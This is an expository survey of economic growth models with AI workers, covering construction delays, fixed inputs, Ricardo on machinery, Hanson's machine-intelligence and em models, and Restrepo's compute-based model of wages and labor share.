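New machines take time to ship and install, and buildings take longer. To see the effect, suppose one machine makes r machines a year and each new machine enters service τ years after it leaves the factory. The machines that start work today date from τ years ago, when the stock was smaller by a factor of exp(−g × τ). The growth rate therefore has to satisfy

g = r × exp(−g × τ).

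These rates are compounded continuously, because machines now join production throughout the year instead of at the end. The table gives the growth rate in percent a year.

| Delay | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 3 months | 82 | 141 | 383 |
| 6 months | 70 | 113 | 265 |
| 1 year | 57 | 85 | 175 |
| 2 years | 43 | 60 | 110 |

Construction delays slow fast-growing economies the most. Without a delay, machines ten times as productive make the economy grow ten times as fast. With a two-year delay, the economy grows only about 2.6 times as fast, and faster construction becomes more valuable than better machines.

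If the delay differs between goods, *The AI Industrial Explosion* multiplies the required stock of each good by exp(g × τ), where g is the growth rate and τ is that good's delay. The growth rate then appears inside the matrix, so the calculation starts from a guess, finds the eigenvalue, corrects the guess and repeats until the rate stops changing. In the two-good example, a half-year delay for equipment alone lowers growth from 67 to 55 percent, and the same delay for robots alone lowers it to 60 percent.

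### One good that nobody can make

A delay only slows growth, but an indispensable input that no process can increase ends it. Suppose the original two-good economy also needs 0.1 plots of land per unit of yearly output and has 500 plots. Starting from 300 robots and 600 units of equipment, it makes 600 units in the first year, then 1,000, 1,667, 2,778 and 4,630. In the sixth year it reaches 5,000, the most that 500 plots can support.

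In von Neumann's terms, each process takes in land and returns the same amount, so the growth factor can't exceed one. Further robots and equipment have no use, so their price falls to zero and land has all the value. If production needed only a hundredth as much land, growth would last nine years longer and then stop in the same way. Ricardo made this point in an 1814 letter that Kurz and Salvadori quote, writing that profits would never fall if people could "tack a piece of fresh fertile land to our Island" whenever capital grew.

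The weak links described earlier, tasks that only people can do, would cap output just as land does here.

### When AI helps to make AI

In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, Jackson and Kanik (2026) study an economy where AI helps to produce AI but people remain necessary. They distinguish three groups of workers. AI can replace "substitutable" workers, such as customer service staff. It can't replace "complementary" workers, such as machine learning engineers, who help to build AI. It also can't replace a third group, which includes nurses, but these workers don't help to build AI.

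In the baseline version, only people build AI. As AI becomes more productive, it pushes substitutable workers out of making consumer goods, and they move to the AI sector. Once they have all moved, the share of output that firms spend on AI stops rising. Output still rises whenever AI improves, although Jackson and Kanik describe the baseline as stagnating from then on. With their illustrative values, a 1 percent increase in AI productivity raises output by a third of a percent.

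In the other version, which they call AI-in-AI, AI can also replace substitutable workers in the AI sector. Wages and output are the same as in the baseline until the baseline levels off. After that, better AI has the added benefit of making AI itself cheaper to produce. Their equations imply that a 1 percent improvement in AI eventually raises output by two-thirds of a percent, twice as much as in the baseline.

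The wage gap also keeps widening in the AI-in-AI version. Complementary workers earn 25 times as much as substitutable ones by the time AI is five times as productive as when firms first adopted it, and 100 times as much when AI is ten times as productive. In the baseline, the ratio levels off at three.

This growth still differs in kind from von Neumann's. Output rises only because Jackson and Kanik assume that AI keeps getting more productive. The fixed supply of machine learning engineers limits output, as land does in the two-good economy. If AI could also do the engineers' work, and one unit of AI could make more than one new unit, the equations would have no finite solution, because production in this model takes no time. In von Neumann's model each round of production takes a year, so the same technology would lead to steady exponential growth.

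## Early models of machine intelligence and brain emulations

Economists studied machines that replace workers long before computers existed. Ricardo originally believed that machinery benefited every class, apart from some temporary disruption. In a chapter written for the 1821 edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, he acknowledged that he had changed his mind and concluded that machinery could seriously harm workers.

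In Ricardo's example, a capitalist spends £13,000 a year on wages, and the workers make food and other necessities worth £15,000. The capitalist consumes the £2,000 profit. One year, half of the workers build a machine instead. The capitalist ends that year with a machine worth £7,500 and necessities worth £7,500, the same total as before. But after taking the usual profit, the capitalist has only £5,500 for the next year's wages. The capitalist loses nothing as long as the machine keeps yielding £2,000 a year, but total wages fall by more than half.

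Ricardo still opposed discouraging machinery. He thought higher profits would lead to more saving and eventually to more jobs, and that capital that couldn't buy machines at home would go abroad. He was also reassured that "machinery cannot be worked without the assistance of men," a safeguard that AI workers would remove.

Samuelson (1988), in *Mathematical Vindication of Ricardo on Machinery*, confirmed the argument with a robot that "can do exactly the work of one man" (quoted in Hoon). His example shows that an invention worth adopting can lower total output even when the economy uses its resources efficiently, which the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell had denied. If the population adjusts until wages are just enough to live on, as Ricardo assumed, the robot shrinks the population and lowers total wages by more than it raises rent and interest.

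### Workers who can copy themselves

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) considered workers who are software. He assumed that people would learn to simulate a brain before they understood intelligence well enough to design it. A simulated brain, or upload, could copy itself, and the copy would start work immediately, with no childhood or training.

In Hanson's example, an upload works as a contract lawyer. Suppose contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, while a copy's computer and body cost $10,000 a year, including repayments on the loan that bought them. The copy keeps $90,000 after these costs, so investors will lend the money. Copying continues, pushing the wage down until it reaches the least that any capable upload will accept. A few willing lawyers are enough for this to happen, and many of the world's contract lawyers could end up as copies of one person.

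The number of uploads could therefore grow as fast as factories could build computers and bodies for them. Hanson expected wages to fall for both humans and uploads, but total wealth to rise. A human who owned shares in the firms that lend to uploads could stop working and still get richer. Hanson preferred to tax uploads and give the proceeds to people without such assets, rather than ban uploads.

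The essay does not include a growth rate. Four years later, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) doubted that any single technology could quickly make the world economy grow much faster. It would have to improve almost every kind of investment, because any inputs it left unimproved would become bottlenecks. Cheap computers, for instance, are of limited use without people trained to apply them. Hanson thought the combined effect of all new technologies might bring fast growth in about a century and a half.

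Machines that can replace people come close to meeting this condition, since nearly all production uses labor. Hanson (1998) announced a first formal model of such machines in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* in September of that year. In the model, growth could easily become ten times as fast, while wages could fall as quickly as computer prices.

### Hanson's growth model

The later version of the paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, starts from a Cobb-Douglas production function:

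Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ.

Here A is the general level of technology, L is labor, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital, including education. Labor is the number of humans plus the number of machines that can do a human's work. Each such machine costs the same as an ordinary computer, and this price, P, falls at a constant rate c.

An investor who buys a computer gives up interest on the money and also loses value as newer computers get cheaper. The computer therefore has to earn

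(interest rate + c) × P

a year. If prices halve every two years, c is about 35 percent, so with interest at 5 percent a $1,000 computer has to earn about $400 in its first year. While people work for less than a machine worker has to earn, nobody builds machine workers. Wages rise with output per person during this time and computers get cheaper, so eventually the two amounts meet. From then on, investors keep adding machine workers until the wage equals what a machine has to earn.

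The growth rate of output is the growth rate of A plus the growth rates of the three inputs, each multiplied by its exponent. Hanson assumes a constant interest rate, so ordinary capital grows at the same rate as output, g. The number of computers grows faster, at g + c, because spending on them keeps pace with output while each one gets cheaper.

Before machines replace people, labor grows only as fast as the human population, at the rate n. Afterward it consists almost entirely of machines and also grows at g + c. Writing a for the growth rate of A and solving for g gives

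before: g = (a + α × n + γ × c) / (1 − β − γ)

after: g = (a + (α + γ) × c) / (1 − α − β − γ).

Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. The population grows by 1.5 percent a year, general technology improves by 1 percent, and computer prices halve every two years. Growth is then 4.3 percent a year (0.0207 / 0.48) before the change and 45 percent (0.1036 / 0.23) after it. Output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years.

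The change affects both parts of the fraction. Falling computer prices now make all labor cheaper, which raises the numerator, and labor now grows with output, which lowers the denominator. Most of the speed-up comes from the prices, as the formulas show for other rates of decline:

| Computer prices halve every | Growth before (percent a year) | Growth after (percent a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4.3 | 45 |
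| 4 years | 3.6 | 25 |
| 10 years | 3.2 | 12 |
| never | 2.9 | 4.3 |

If computers stopped getting cheaper, replacing every worker with a machine would raise growth by only about half. Hanson's forecast therefore depends heavily on how fast the price of compute falls. Automation seems to have worked similarly in the past, though much more slowly. Jones and Tonetti (2026) find that in key sectors of the US economy, the productivity of capital in individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labor. In their account, automation helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines.

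### Why wages fall while owners get richer

Once machine workers are common, nobody pays a human more than a machine costs for the same work. Wages therefore fall with computer prices, halving every two years, unless interest rates rise very rapidly. The number of machine workers grows by 80 percent a year, the sum of 45 percent output growth and the 35 percent fall in prices, so output per worker shrinks. With everything set at 100 when machines already do most of the work, the economy develops like this:

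| Year | Output | Machine workers | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 246 | 492 | 50 |
| 4 | 606 | 2,420 | 25 |
| 6 | 1,490 | 11,900 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 9,030 | 289,000 | 3.1 |

A human household that owns a fixed fraction of all capital does well, because its income from capital grows as fast as output. If it starts with 60 units of income from wages and 40 from capital, after four years it has 15 from wages and 242 from capital. To keep its fraction, it has to reinvest as large a share of its income as other owners do. A household with no capital loses three-quarters of its income in the same four years. Hanson notes that wages could fall below what a human needs to survive, if machines can be run for less.

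Caselli and Manning reach a more hopeful conclusion in a paper whose abstract appears in Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019). Under assumptions they consider plausible, new technology raises average wages if investment goods get cheaper relative to consumer goods. Computers also get cheaper in this sense in Hanson's model, but wages still collapse. The models can differ because workers benefit from cheaper capital when labor remains scarce. In Hanson's economy, labor is as easy to produce as computers, and the exponents add up to only 0.77. The other 23 percent of output behaves like the income of a fixed factor, such as land, whose owners gain from cheap labor.

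### Jobs reserved for humans

Customers may insist on humans for some services, perhaps because being served by a real person confers status. If such jobs still account for 5 percent of output, the economy in Hanson's model grows by 31 percent a year and doubles every 27 months instead of every 18.

Wages then rise with output in the long run, but they drop sharply at first because humans' share of output falls from 25 percent to 5 percent. At an unchanged level of output, this cuts wages by 80 percent. Wages grow by about 30 percent a year after the drop, so they take more than five years to recover.

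Hanson assumes the 5 percent, and the true figure could be much higher. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* argues that even a very mild preference for human services could keep the labor share high or drive it toward 100 percent. As machines multiply, an extra unit of their output eventually adds little to anyone's life, while human labor remains limited by the number of people. In Hanson's formula, a higher human share would mean slower growth and higher wages.

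### Learning by doing

In the model so far, technology improves at a fixed pace, however large the economy. In another variation, Hanson lets it improve with experience, which economists call learning by doing. General technology rises with the total amount produced to date, and computer prices fall with the total use of computers to date. Hanson sets the strength of both effects so that the economy still doubles every 16 years before machines replace people. Each doubling of total production then raises general technology by about 17 percent, and each doubling of total computer use cuts computer prices by about 46 percent.

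Growth now feeds on itself, because more output means more experience and therefore better technology. Human population growth is the only push from outside. The growth rate becomes

g = α × n / (1 − β − φ − γ / (1 − ψ)),

where φ is 0.232 and measures learning in general technology, and ψ is 0.889 and measures learning in computers. When machines take over some human work, part of α moves to γ. Since 1 − ψ is only about 0.11, each unit that moves counts ninefold in the denominator.

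Lowering α from 0.25 to 0.241 shifts less than 1 percent of output from humans to computers, but it cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. If technology improves at a fixed pace, the same shift cuts the doubling time only to 14 years. At an α of 0.24, the denominator is negative, so steady growth is impossible and the growth rate keeps rising.

The 13-month doubling time depends on numbers that almost cancel out. If ψ were 0.85, growth before the shift would be 2.8 percent, and the economy would double every 14 years after the same amount of work moved to computers. Steady growth would still break down, but only when α fell below about 0.23. The breakdown is therefore a more robust result than any particular doubling time.

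### Taking over jobs one at a time

In the simplest model, machines become able to do every human job at the same moment. Hanson's next version has a moving frontier like the one in Korinek and Suh's model, but it ranks jobs by how much better people are at them than computers are. The border between computers' jobs and people's jobs moves up this ranking as computers get cheaper.

Hanson's 2008 IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity* compares the spread of machines into human jobs to a rising sea. The jobs people do best are high ground, and the low-lying jobs flood first. When a job floods, some people lose their work, but the remaining human jobs become more valuable, as car designers' jobs did when cars were mass-produced. So far the gains have mostly outweighed the losses. That could change if the water reached a wide plateau, where a small further rise would flood many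 jobs at once.

How fast computers take over jobs depends on two relationships. At the border between human and computer jobs, people and computers are equally good value, so the human wage equals the yearly cost of a computer times the human advantage in that job. Human workers' total income is proportional to the share of jobs they still do. Suppose the human advantage is three times as large in the job at the 75 percent mark as in the one at the 25 percent mark. As the border moves from the 25 percent mark to the 75 percent mark, the human advantage there triples and the human share of jobs falls to a third, from 75 to 25 percent. This move therefore requires a ninefold rise in output per person relative to the cost of a computer.

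Hanson calculates that computers could go from doing 25 percent of jobs to 75 percent in four years. Over that time, computer prices fall to a quarter, and output per person multiplies by 2.4 if it grows by 22 percent a year. Together, these changes are more than enough to produce the shift. The result doesn't depend much on such fast growth, since the shift would take about six years even at the 2.8 percent that Hanson's model gives for the time before machine workers.

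Wages would fall by about a fifth over the four years, and by about 60 percent over the six, because slower growth does less to offset the lost jobs. If there is a limit to how much better people are than computers at any job, wages eventually fall almost as fast as computer prices, but they can keep rising if there is no limit and people's advantage rises steeply enough toward the last jobs to be automated. A version of the model that separates hardware from software and human labor from education gives similar results.

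Elliott's *Computer Technology, Human Labor, and Long-Run Economic Growth* also models machines taking over tasks from people. The model uses a forecast of computer ability to project economic growth. With plausible forecasts, growth is well above that of the past century. In another version, Elliott kept the shares of income going to labor and capital fixed so that the model could match historical data. This version projects even more extreme growth for high levels of computer ability.

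Another version of *Computer Technology, Human Labor, and Long-Run Economic Growth* compares the next few decades with the distant future. Wages rise in the near term but lag behind output, and the labor share falls. Limited resources, differences in workers' skills and differences in the skills each sector requires hardly slow growth over those decades but reduce it substantially in the very long run, so a few decades of fast growth would not show that these limits are absent. Skill differences also make wages much more unequal.

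The number of tasks left for people may matter more than the kind. Elliott (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, Robots, and Work*, points out that an economy based on work could function even if computers took the nonroutine tasks and left people the routine ones.

### How conservative the estimate is

Hanson calls the 45 percent figure conservative, mainly for two reasons. In his model, technology improves no faster when the economy grows faster, although the learning-by-doing version suggests that it would. The model also has diminishing returns to all inputs together, so doubling every input raises output by only 71 percent. If the exponents were 20 percent larger, and general technology improved more slowly so that growth before the change stayed the same, output would double in less than six months.

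Other assumptions are generous. New capital is ready for use as soon as someone pays for it, and it never wears out. Delays and wear directly reduce the growth rate in the AK economies of the earlier sections, but not in Hanson's model, where diminishing returns tie long-run growth to the pace of technology and computer prices. In his model, delays make the economy smaller at each date. With interest at 50 percent a year, a one-year wait for all new capital would cut output to about a fifth of what it would otherwise be. This would set the economy back by almost four years, but it would still grow by 45 percent a year. A lower saving rate would likewise make the economy smaller without slowing its long-run growth.

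The steady fall in computer prices is a more doubtful assumption, since the 45 percent figure depends on it and the model doesn't explain it. The production function also favors fast growth. Hanson describes jobs as strong complements, but in a Cobb-Douglas function they are not gross complements, so the model leaves out the weak links described earlier.

### The economy of *The Age of Em*

Hanson returned to uploads in *The Age of Em* (2016), calling them "ems," short for brain emulations. In a talk about the book, Hanson explained why ems might come before other human-level AI. Experienced AI researchers usually told Hanson that their field had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human abilities in 20 years, which would put the goal two to four centuries away. AI software has since advanced much faster than that, while brain emulation remains far off. The economic argument depends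 mostly on workers being cheap to copy, so much of it also applies to other AI workers.

Firms in an em economy would train a few ems intensively and then copy the best. Competition would push em wages close to subsistence, which for an em means the cost of hardware, energy and space. Biological humans would live off their property. The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's at George Mason University, summed up this outlook as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots," according to ThinkProgress' *Bryan Caplan's Case For Socialism*. Julian Simon was an economist who expected growing abundance, and Thomas Malthus thought population growth would keep workers poor. ThinkProgress replied that the real divide would be between capital and labor, as in Marx. In Hanson's growth model, too, humans who own nothing would fare no better than the machines.

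Caplan became the book's most persistent critic. On Econlib, Caplan accepted brain emulation for the sake of argument but found that the reasoning from there "simply isn't very rigorous." The main dispute was about slavery. In a later Econlib post (2016), Caplan argued that the humans who made the first ems would choose docile people to copy and would treat the copies as slaves. Slavery is usually less attractive because employers have trouble finding out how much a worker could do, but with ems they could test a few dozen copies under extreme pressure and then demand the same performance from all the others. According to *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, Caplan concluded that at least 90 percent of the book's details would then be wrong.

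Hanson answered that most of the book didn't depend on how docile ems were. According to Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson read up on the economics of slavery for Overcoming Bias' *The Future of Slavery* and still found no reason to expect that all ems would be slaves. Hanson had never claimed that no ems would be slaves.

Whether ems are legally free or enslaved matters greatly for the ems themselves but little for growth and wages. A free em borrows to pay for its hardware and repays the loan from its wages, while a slave's owner buys the hardware and keeps what the em earns. In both cases, copying continues until another em's work just covers its costs. Hanson defended near-subsistence wages as historically normal, and Caplan replied that no parent would find that comforting. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, published on Overcoming Bias, Hanson responded that his book was meant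 to inform readers, whether or not they liked the future it described.

Caplan's other major objection, in Bet On It's *The Age of Em*, is that biological humans would probably be wiped out within a year of the em era's start, rather than grow rich as forecast. Hanson offers "a reasonable hope" that they would survive, with few guarantees. One reason for this hope, given in the 1994 essay, is that groups who live, trade and work together seldom go to war. Hanson therefore advised integrating uploads into society and warned against treating them as property. If ems started out as slaves, as Caplan expects, humans would be ignoring that advice.

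### Could an economy double every month?

Hanson expects an em economy to double about every month, which would multiply output by about 4,000 in a year. The growth model's 45 percent rate would multiply it by 1.6. The model would produce monthly doubling only if its exponents added up to about 0.99 instead of 0.77.

One argument for the faster rate comes from history. According to IEEE Spectrum, the human population doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers and about every 900 years among farmers. The industrial economy doubles every 15 years. Growth became about 250 times as fast in the first transition and 60 times as fast in the second. Hanson writes that after another similar transition, the economy would double in a week to a month, but dividing 15 years by those two factors gives three weeks to three months.

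Two past transitions are a weak basis for predicting a third. Hanson's growth paper cites an earlier extrapolation of this kind, whose median prediction was that the economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025, but that date has passed without such a change.

In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that factories can usually double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months, so an AK economy whose factories also made its workers could double every month or so. A reader on Econlib (2016) argued that each brain emulation needs hardware, electricity and a place connected to a communications network, so the number of emulations can double every month only if the supply of all three does too.

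## Compute as the economy's labor force: Restrepo's model

In Hanson's basic model, every machine worker costs the same, whatever job it does. In Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed*, each task takes its own amount of compute, and these differences help to determine the wage. Restrepo, an economist at Yale who joined Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council in May 2025, treats the economy as a long list of tasks that people or computers can do. The total amount of work on a task is

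people working on it + compute used on it / α,

where α is the compute needed to replace one person at that task. If nobody knows how to do the task with computers, α is infinite.

Restrepo assumes that compute grows without limit and that the economy develops AGI, which here means that every α falls to a finite number and settles there. People and compute are the only inputs, and production has constant returns to scale.

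AGI in this sense makes automation possible but not always worthwhile, since firms may have better uses for their compute. The definition includes even work that seems to need a human touch. Restrepo imagines an AI therapist that is as good as the best in the world, is available at any hour and never gets tired. He argues that enough compute could make up for its not being human, so in the model such a task has a high α.

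### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Restrepo calls a kind of work a bottleneck if output can't keep growing unless the amount of that work, or the value of an extra unit of it, also grows without limit. Likely examples are producing food and energy, delivering goods and doing science. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work and the value of an extra unit both stay within bounds. Restrepo suggests crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics as examples.

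Bottlenecks include more than the weak links of earlier sections. In the general production function from the first section, labor is a bottleneck at any finite elasticity of substitution. Even if the elasticity is above one, so that output can grow without more labor, the value of an extra worker rises without limit. Work is supplementary only if people will accept substitutes for it at a price that eventually stops rising.

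### An economy of bread and wine

Suppose an economy has ten workers and produces only bread and wine. Each worker can make one unit of either in a year, and output is the square root of the product of the two quantities. It takes one unit of compute to replace a baker and four to replace a winemaker. The algorithms for both tasks already exist, so only the amount of compute changes.

Without compute, five people bake, five make wine, and each earns 0.5. The first units of compute go into baking, where each replaces one worker, and the displaced bakers switch to wine. A unit of compute is worth as much as an extra worker, so output rises but the wage doesn't. Once compute reaches 10, computers bake all the bread and people make all the wine. More compute now makes wine scarcer relative to bread, which raises the wage. When compute reaches 40, a winemaker earns 1, the same as the combined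 earnings of the four units of compute that could do the job. From then on, computers make wine as well, and the wage stays at 1.

| Compute | Output | Wage | Earnings per unit of compute | Labor share (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.5 | – | 100 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 50 |
| 40 | 20 | 1 | 0.25 | 50 |
| 400 | 110 | 1 | 0.25 | 9 |
| 4,000 | 1,010 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |

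### Why every such economy ends up the same way

Restrepo proves that the two premises lead to the same pattern for any production function of this type. Firms eventually automate all bottleneck work. Output can grow without limit because firms could spread their compute over every task. If only people did some bottleneck task, the amount of that work would stay fixed, so the value of an extra unit of it would keep rising until it exceeded the cost of the compute needed to do it.

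Output then becomes a constant times compute plus a constant times labor, even if the two used to multiply each other. In the example, each winemaker saves four units of compute, so the economy produces as much as it would with no workers and 40 more units of compute. With constant returns, output is proportional to that total:

output = 0.25 × (compute + 40).

Output therefore grows as fast as compute in the long run, even without other technical progress. Raising compute from 400 to 4,000 units multiplies output by 9.2, and the next tenfold increase multiplies it by 9.9.

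Workers earn the value of the compute they save. They move to the tasks that are hardest for computers, so the highest α among the tasks they can do limits their wage. This limit doesn't rise with output, so the labor share goes to zero.

Restrepo uses estimates of 10^21 operations per second for all the world's computers and 10^15 to 10^18 for one human brain. By these estimates, eight billion people still have at least 8,000 times as much computing power as all computers combined. But Restrepo also cites an estimate that computers could eventually reach 10^54 operations per second, at which point labor's share of income would be practically zero.

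People can keep doing supplementary work, but it doesn't offer rising wages either. Suppose the example also has musicians. Each adds 0.5 to output however rich everyone becomes, and replacing one takes four units of compute. Those four units earn 1 elsewhere, so nobody automates music, and the musicians keep their jobs permanently at a wage of 0.5. If their work became worth more than 1, computers would take it over.

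Zhu (2026), in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*, expresses a similar wage limit in dollars. At 2024–25 rental prices for AI chips, Zhu's illustrative limit is $1 to $10 an hour for work that requires a frontier model and 5 to 20 cents an hour for work that a small model can do. These figures probably understate the limit, because they are based on chip rents of only a few dollars an hour, from a time when AI could replace few professionals. If a chip could do a professional's job, firms would bid up its rent until the supply of chips caught up.

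### Why comparative advantage doesn't keep wages rising

According to Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, people should specialize in what they do relatively well, even if someone else is better at everything. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 post republished in 2026, applies this to AI. Suppose a gigaflop of compute can produce $1,000 of value as a doctor or $2,000 as an engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. Using the compute for medicine would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering, so the human keeps the job.

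In the bread-and-wine economy, computers bake, people make wine, and wages rise while compute is between 10 and 40. But as compute grows, bread output rises while wine output stays at ten units, and eventually an extra loaf is worth so little that compute is better used to make wine. In the same way, each additional AI engineer would make engineering less valuable, until medicine became the better use of compute. In *We Wont Be Missed*, the slides for the paper, Restrepo points out that Ricardo's principle allows one country to produce both goods if it is large enough.

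Noahpinion argues that compute won't become too abundant for comparative advantage to matter, because a richer society has more to spend, so the value of AI's best use, and with it the opportunity cost of using AI for anything else, keeps rising without limit. In Restrepo's model, the value of compute doesn't keep rising, because society gets richer by adding compute. In the example, the earnings of a unit of compute fall from 0.5 to 0.25 and stay there.

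The argument for specialization holds if compute stops growing. With compute fixed at 20, people would make all the wine and receive half of all income forever, but they would earn only 0.71, less than the 1 they would earn with more compute. Limiting data centers, as Noahpinion now recommends, would therefore protect workers' share of income in this economy but not their wages. Noahpinion wants a limit because AI might use up land and energy that people need, but the example includes neither land nor energy.

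Comparative advantage still gives workers a one-time gain. The wage doubles only because wine takes four times as much compute as bread. If each took one unit, the wage would stay at 0.5 however much compute there was. Better algorithms therefore don't change the long-run wage if they cut both compute requirements by the same proportion, but they lower it if they cut only the requirement for wine.

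### Gradual and sudden transitions

The wage in the example never falls, because the algorithms exist from the start and only compute is scarce. Restrepo shows more generally that total wages rise smoothly when compute is the limit. An occupation's wage can still fall temporarily as computers take over one of its tasks and people gradually move to the others. Firms first automate the tasks that need the least compute.

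When algorithms rather than compute limit automation, wages can change abruptly. Suppose the economy already has 400 units of compute but no algorithm for baking or winemaking, and the baking algorithm arrives first.

| Available algorithms | Output | Wage | Labor share (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Baking | 63 | 3.16 | 50 |
| Baking and winemaking | 110 | 1 | 9 |

The winemaking algorithm raises output by 74 percent and cuts the wage by 68 percent. Before it arrives, workers earn a premium because only they can make a scarce good, and the premium grows with compute. If the algorithm arrived when the economy had 4,000 units of compute, the wage would fall from 10 to 1.

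Restrepo proves that, in this kind of transition, wages always drop when computers become able to do the last task open to a group of workers. When other tasks remain, automating one can raise or lower wages. The long-run wage is the same in both kinds of transition, but sudden drops leave workers little time to adjust. Restrepo therefore sees how to share this risk as a central policy question.

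Restrepo's slides give one reason to expect a smoother path. If research and other very valuable uses take up most of the compute, little will be left for automating everything else. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, expect compute to limit automation in some tasks and AI's abilities to limit it in others. They cite ARC-AGI-2, a test of whether AI can work out unfamiliar rules, as an example of a skill that might need vastly more compute. The best AI score on it was then 16 percent, but later models soon scored far higher.

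Restrepo takes the arrival of algorithms as given. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, make it depend on production, because doing a task generates data that help computers learn it. If tasks are gross complements, the economy keeps needing the work that people still do, and this work keeps generating data until computers can do it too. Wages rise at first and then stagnate, as in Restrepo's model.

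If tasks can replace one another well enough, production can instead concentrate in the tasks with the most data. People then keep doing the other tasks, and their wages grow without limit. Weak links therefore protect workers for a while but hurt them in the long run. The long run may be far off, because Farboodi and colleagues also find that the last tasks take a very long time to automate when the capital stock is fixed.

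### Can workers end up worse off than before AGI?

Restrepo argues that total wages can't fall below their level before AGI. Suppose a representative 1 percent of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as people did before AGI. With constant returns, they would produce 1 percent of the old output. The rest of the economy would lose what they currently add, which under competition equals their wages. If the zone produced more than that, moving people there would raise total output, but a competitive economy already produces as much as it can. Current wages must therefore be at least as high as the old ones. In the example, a worker who moved to the zone and spent half the year baking and half making wine would produce 0.5, half the wage available outside it.

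The argument fails if the people in the zone need something that the AI economy also uses. Restrepo acknowledges this for land and other limited resources. Total income from wages and those resources would still rise, but workers who owned none of them could lose. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* puts the chance of wages falling that far at roughly one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100, largely because of limits on land and energy. These figures are one author's guesses, not results from a model.

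Ordinary tools cause the same problem even without a shortage of land, because owners can shift capital from workers' equipment into robots, as in Hoon's model. In a similar model from a forum post by Trammell, the wage halves each time capital working without people becomes four times as productive, if equipment has an exponent of a third in the production function of the sector that employs people. People in the zone would have to pay as much to rent their tools as capital could earn on its own. If they owned the tools, they could carry on as before. The argument therefore holds better for people's combined income from work and property than for their wages.

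Restrepo's comparison also starts from an economy with no automation. Thompson and colleagues object that workers might still lose in going from today's partial automation to full automation. In the last table, for example, a wage of 1 is twice the original 0.5 but less than a third of what workers earned when computers could only bake. Thompson and colleagues also cite evidence that wages have fallen when automation took over the most expert parts of a job.

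*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) gives a more optimistic forecast for further automation. It proves that in a competitive economy with constant returns, the labor share that maximizes the wage depends only on capital per worker. It estimates that the labor share is currently above that level, so more automation should raise average wages, though some workers could lose. This fits the early part of the path in the table, when the wage is still rising, but doesn't rule out a fall once automation pushes the labor share below the wage-maximizing level.

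All these results assume that workers receive what they add to output. The discussants warn that extreme inequality could give the shareholders of AI companies enough political power to change that, and that people might then depend on redistribution.

### Scarce inputs, changing tastes and human performers

The discussants mainly object that the production function's only inputs are people and compute. Materials such as rare earths could limit growth even if AI did all the work, so AI would have to replace materials, space and energy as well. In the example, if vineyards could yield at most 50 units of wine, output would eventually grow only half as fast as compute, and the vineyards' owners would receive nearly half of all income.

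Restrepo also combines production and consumers' tastes in one function with constant returns, so people in the model who become ten times richer want ten times as much of everything. Thompson and colleagues note that people actually spend a growing share of their income on things like health care, entertainment and education as they get richer. They may also have enough of some goods, or want others mainly for status. Some may want to keep working because they find it fulfilling. Any of these could change which work is supplementary, and Restrepo agrees that the boundary depends on future preferences.

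The discussants give sport as an example of work that compute can't replace, because people want to watch humans struggle and win. They don't think this threatens growth, because output can keep rising as long as enough tasks can be automated. Restrepo doubts that sport or art could be a bottleneck, since both compete with AI-generated entertainment. Their value also depends on culture, and Restrepo remarks that the American football star Tom Brady would be poor in Colombia. Even if everyone considered an art priceless, only a few performers would earn rising wages, so such work could not support workers in general. But if people spent a constant fraction of their income on those performers, the labor share would not go to zero.

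*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) replies to Restrepo that checking AI's work will remain a human bottleneck. In its model, adding AI workers without enough human oversight produces output that only looks valuable and reduces the capital stock. If people in the bread-and-wine economy did checking that computers could never do, instead of making wine, they would keep half of all income. Their wage would rise with the square root of compute, but output would grow only half as fast as compute. The disagreement is about whether AI can learn to check its own work reliably, since Restrepo's definition of AGI assumes that it can.

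### Where the compute comes from

Restrepo takes the growth rate of compute as given, so the model can't predict how fast the economy will grow. Thompson and colleagues urge economists to model the production of compute too, partly because improvements in hardware have slowed. They also cite a study of computer vision, which estimates that even if the cost of automation halved every year, firms would still find it worthwhile for decades to employ people at tasks that AI can already do. If costs fell too slowly, investment in compute might never take off.

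The example shows what this would mean for Restrepo's results. Suppose a unit of compute costs one unit of output and 5 percent of compute wears out each year. As in the AK economies of earlier sections, compute then grows in the long run at

saving rate × 0.25 − 0.05.

With a saving rate of 40 percent, compute and output eventually grow by 5 percent a year. If compute cost half as much, they would grow by 15 percent. But at the original price, with a saving rate of 15 percent, compute would stop growing at 120 units. The wage would still be 1, but workers would keep a quarter of all income, even though computers could do every job.

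## AI workers that also produce ideas: growth without limit in finite time

AI workers that can do every job can also do research. In most of the models in the previous sections, technology stays constant or improves at a set pace. If AI workers do research, better technology raises output, higher output pays for more AI workers, and more AI workers improve technology faster. Whether this loop speeds up or slows down depends largely on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If it speeds up, output in the usual equations becomes infinite in finite time.

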